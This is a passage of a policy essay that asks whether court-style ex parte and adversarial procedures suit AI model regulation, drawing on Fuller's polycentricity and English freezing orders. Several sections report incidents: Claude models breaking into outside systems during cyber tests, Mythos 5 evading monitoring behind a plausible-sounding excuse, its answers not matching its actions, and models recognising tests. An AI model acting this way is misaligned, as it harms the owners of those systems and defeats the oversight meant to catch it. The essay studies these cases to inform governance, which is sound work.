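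English courts would not excuse an applicant's ignorance of facts that proper inquiries would have revealed. A similar duty could require developers to measure how often a model recognises each important test and how its behaviour changes when it does, and to use tests that are harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. If a developer still could not say what its results meant, it would have to tell the regulator.

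The duty could also require a developer to search its own records, which can be a large task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged and found nothing else as serious.

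In *Brink's Mat*, the amount of inquiry required depended partly on the likely effect of the order and the time available. By that standard, the first search might satisfy the duty of a developer with only a few days, but a developer with several months before a launch should do something closer to the second. Even a search of that size can miss relevant conduct when an AI model does the reading. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning contained a plausible-sounding excuse.

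If developers don't know the adverse facts, an opponent who can only read their files may not find them either. This is the best reason to doubt that an opponent would help. But the fourth break-in came to light because Anthropic was preparing material for an outsider. An opponent could also have used the published figures alone to dispute that a low attack rate showed the model was safe, and asked for a better test. Developers' ignorance of adverse facts therefore weakens the case for relying on candour at least as much as the case for an opponent. It also means that an opponent needs the power to commission tests as well as demand documents.

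In C, the premise is usually false for a simpler reason. The government or its informant makes the accusation, and the developer, which knows the most about the model, has not been heard.

### Premise 5: the regulator resembles a judge

A regulator has powers that a judge in a private dispute lacks. It can demand documents, hire experts and test the model itself. A regulator that can do all of this has much less need for an opposing party to challenge the developer's submission.

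Government testing can give a regulator evidence about a model that does not depend on the developer's word. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. AISI also noted that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result did not show whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

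For the October investigation, AISI could read the models' full reasoning. It learned that when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasons were mostly practical, such as being unable to open an account, while several other models mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. An attack rate alone would not have shown this difference, and a judge who saw only the developer's submission would not have known to ask about it.

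But AISI is not a regulator, and it worked with Anthropic on agreed terms. It also lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so it could only guess why Mythos 5's answers to questions didn't match its behaviour during the task. As in the FBI and Boeing cases, the missing information was in the organisation's private records. A regulator with legal powers could demand the training records, but its staff would have to know which ones to ask for and how to read them. Buhl and colleagues list building enough capacity to review safety cases as an unsolved problem for both governments and companies.

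A regulator that runs its own tests can also make its own mistakes. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of AISI's incident and similar ones that "you just don't test without monitoring", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defended AISI's experiment as good science, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running. AISI then had to investigate an incident its own test had helped cause. It sensibly addressed this conflict of interest by sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

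In A and B, a well-staffed regulator may be much better placed than a judge to learn what a model can do, but only a little better placed to learn what its developer has left out. An opponent would help most with the second task. In C, the regulator is least like a judge, because it both makes the accusation and decides whether it is right.

### Premise 6: the question suits two-sided argument

Some decisions are hard to argue about in court even when everyone is honest and well informed. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that adjudication works only if the people affected can take part meaningfully by presenting evidence and arguments. He called problems that fail this test polycentric, meaning "many centered".

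One of Fuller's examples was a wealthy woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which paintings each should get. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so the museums cannot argue about each painting separately. Fuller compared this to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. A court that set wages and prices would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A three-cent rise in the price of aluminium would affect one set of people and a four-cent rise might affect another, so the court could not settle who the parties were.

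Restrictions on AI models have this quality. Suppose a regulator lets only approved security companies use a new model that is good at hacking. Those companies' clients benefit, hospitals that cannot afford their services do not, and a rival with a slightly weaker model gains customers. If the regulator instead lets everyone use the model but blocks requests to write attack code, a different set of people gains and loses. A hearing between one developer and one opponent would leave out most of the people and companies affected.

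Fuller stressed, however, that polycentricity is a matter of degree and that almost every lawsuit has some polycentric elements. If a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, it may in effect require the company to build them everywhere, which could cause more deaths than it prevents. Courts still decide such cases. An essay from the Cato Institute draws on Fuller's work to place adversary processes on a spectrum from formal adjudication to pure bargaining, and calls them "simply indispensable" for resolving sharply conflicting interests.

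A regulator could hear opposing arguments on the part of its decision that usually has two sides, which is whether the evidence supports a developer's claim about its model. For example, Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign. The model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to tell strong models apart. An opponent could argue that the model should count as over the threshold until a better test shows otherwise. A regulator could hear both arguments and decide between them in an afternoon.

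Choosing the remedy is the polycentric part. Fuller thought only managerial direction and contract were suitable for polycentric problems. Governments already use both for AI. The Commerce Department issued direct orders in June 2026 and then agreed with Anthropic on the conditions for lifting them.

Even the factual part needs a standard for the two sides to argue about. Fuller, following Frege, observed that an accusation presupposes a principle by which someone can condemn the act. DeepMind's reviewers had to define "severe harm" themselves before they could dispute the company's safety case. A legislature that appointed an opponent without saying how much risk is acceptable would create the same problem every time.

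With such a standard, the premise holds for the factual question in A and for C, which usually starts with a specific accusation about a specific model. It is weakest in B, where the developer and the regulator may agree about the danger and the dispute is over who should bear the cost of the restriction.

### Premise 7: the gain exceeds the cost

The value of an opponent depends on how often developers hide or miss something serious, which nobody knows. In the invented example of 1,000 models, even a partly successful opponent could lower the risk among models that appear clean. Whether that justifies the cost depends on how much damage the prevented releases would have done. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that an opponent costs society $50 million per model in staff time and delay, and prevents one harmful release in every 50 reviews. The benefit exceeds the cost if the average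 prevented release would have done more than $2.5 billion of damage. A minor update would rarely do that much damage, but a model that could help someone start an epidemic could easily do more.

Delay would probably be the largest drawback. Thorough outside scrutiny need not take many people, since the review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, but the time that passes matters more than the staffing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so a four-month hearing would have used up more than half of its lead. Defenders would also have waited four months for help in finding flaws. The FDA petitions suggest that an objector may value the delay more than the decision. A regulator could deal with this by setting a deadline for the opponent's response and deciding without the response if it is late.

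Secrets are easier to manage. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group saw redacted versions. An opponent could work under a similar arrangement, though this would be harder if they needed to consult many outside experts, as Britain's special advocates have found.

The most serious objection is that an opponent would make developers more guarded. A company that expects a hostile reader may let its lawyers write the safety submission, stop recording doubts, and avoid tests that could embarrass it. DeepMind published its safety case voluntarily, and Anthropic gave METR passages that it withheld from the public. Either might have shared less with someone whose job was to defeat its application. No study has measured this effect on AI developers.

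A legislature could limit the damage by making disclosure and testing compulsory before it appointed an opponent, so that developers had less freedom to cut back on either. It could also bar the opponent from using a developer's admissions for anything except the decision at hand. Neither measure would make developers write more frankly than the law required. The regulator would give up some voluntary candour for better scrutiny of what developers must disclose, and this exchange looks worse the more forthcoming they already are.

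In A, the premise is most plausible for models that are much more capable than any already available. In B, an opponent is rarely worth the cost unless the restriction would also bind other companies. In C, the developer acts as the opponent at its own expense, if the government will listen to it.

### Which state of affairs to preserve

Even if all seven premises held, two differences between courts and AI regulation would remain. The first is what happens while the decision-maker is unsure. A judge who has heard only one side usually tries to keep things as they are until the other side can speak. A freezing order, for example, leaves the money where it is.

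With an AI model, people disagree about what "as they are" means. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its public release. Anthropic's customers could say that the existing state of affairs was a working product, and officials could say that it was the previous week, when nobody had the model. The law has no uniform default either. Under the safety case tradition, a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, so restraint is the default, whereas California's SB 53 lets developers release models without permission.

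Restraint has effects of its own, though it may look neutral because nothing visible happens. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases and export controls risk concentrating power in a few companies and American agencies. It also warns that keeping models away from attackers could divert money and attention from repairing the weak systems that make attacks dangerous. Other developers keep working while a regulator holds one model back, so the danger the regulator is trying to postpone may come from one of them.

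A regulator would do better to ask which mistake it could undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, and Anthropic did so within hours in June. But a developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy them, run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and no later order can recall every copy.

Suppose a regulator expects decisive test results in a month. If it makes the developer wait and the results are reassuring, the world has lost a month's use of the model. If it allows a hosted release and the results are bad, it can end the release but cannot undo the harm already done. If it allows the developer to publish the weights and the results are bad, it cannot reverse the decision. A return hearing would be almost useless in that last case, so the regulator should hear any opponent before the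 weights are published.

This reasoning supports waiting only when the wait is short and the release would add to the danger. Epoch AI reports a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Holding back another model with the same ability would achieve little. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if criminals exploit a flaw that the model would have helped someone fix.

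### Nobody promises to pay

The second difference is who pays for a wrong decision. In England, an applicant for a one-sided order normally gives an undertaking in damages, but in A the developer makes no such promise to the people its model might harm. They would have to sue afterwards, and might struggle to prove which model an attacker had used or that the attack would have failed without it.

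The undertaking also works as a deterrent. An applicant that may have to pay for a mistake has a reason to check its evidence, even if it thinks an omission would go unnoticed. A developer that overstates the safety of its model risks fines and lawsuits, but has not accepted responsibility in advance for any resulting loss.

A legislature could require an undertaking from developers, backed by insurance or money set aside. That would work reasonably well for moderate harms, such as a break-in that costs a hospital a few million dollars, but badly for the catastrophes that frontier regulation is mainly about. In *Astor*, the judge had to estimate the loss that a freezing order might cause over a few weeks, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a model that might contribute to an epidemic. The damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and money would not help people who had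 died.

The other arrangements have the same gap. A developer in B that wins a restriction by exaggerating does not promise to compensate the rivals who must follow the same rule. In C, the government made no such promise to Anthropic and its customers in June. The losses in B and C are mostly commercial, so a promise to pay could cover them, but for the worst harms in A, the only useful protection is to find the mistake before the release.
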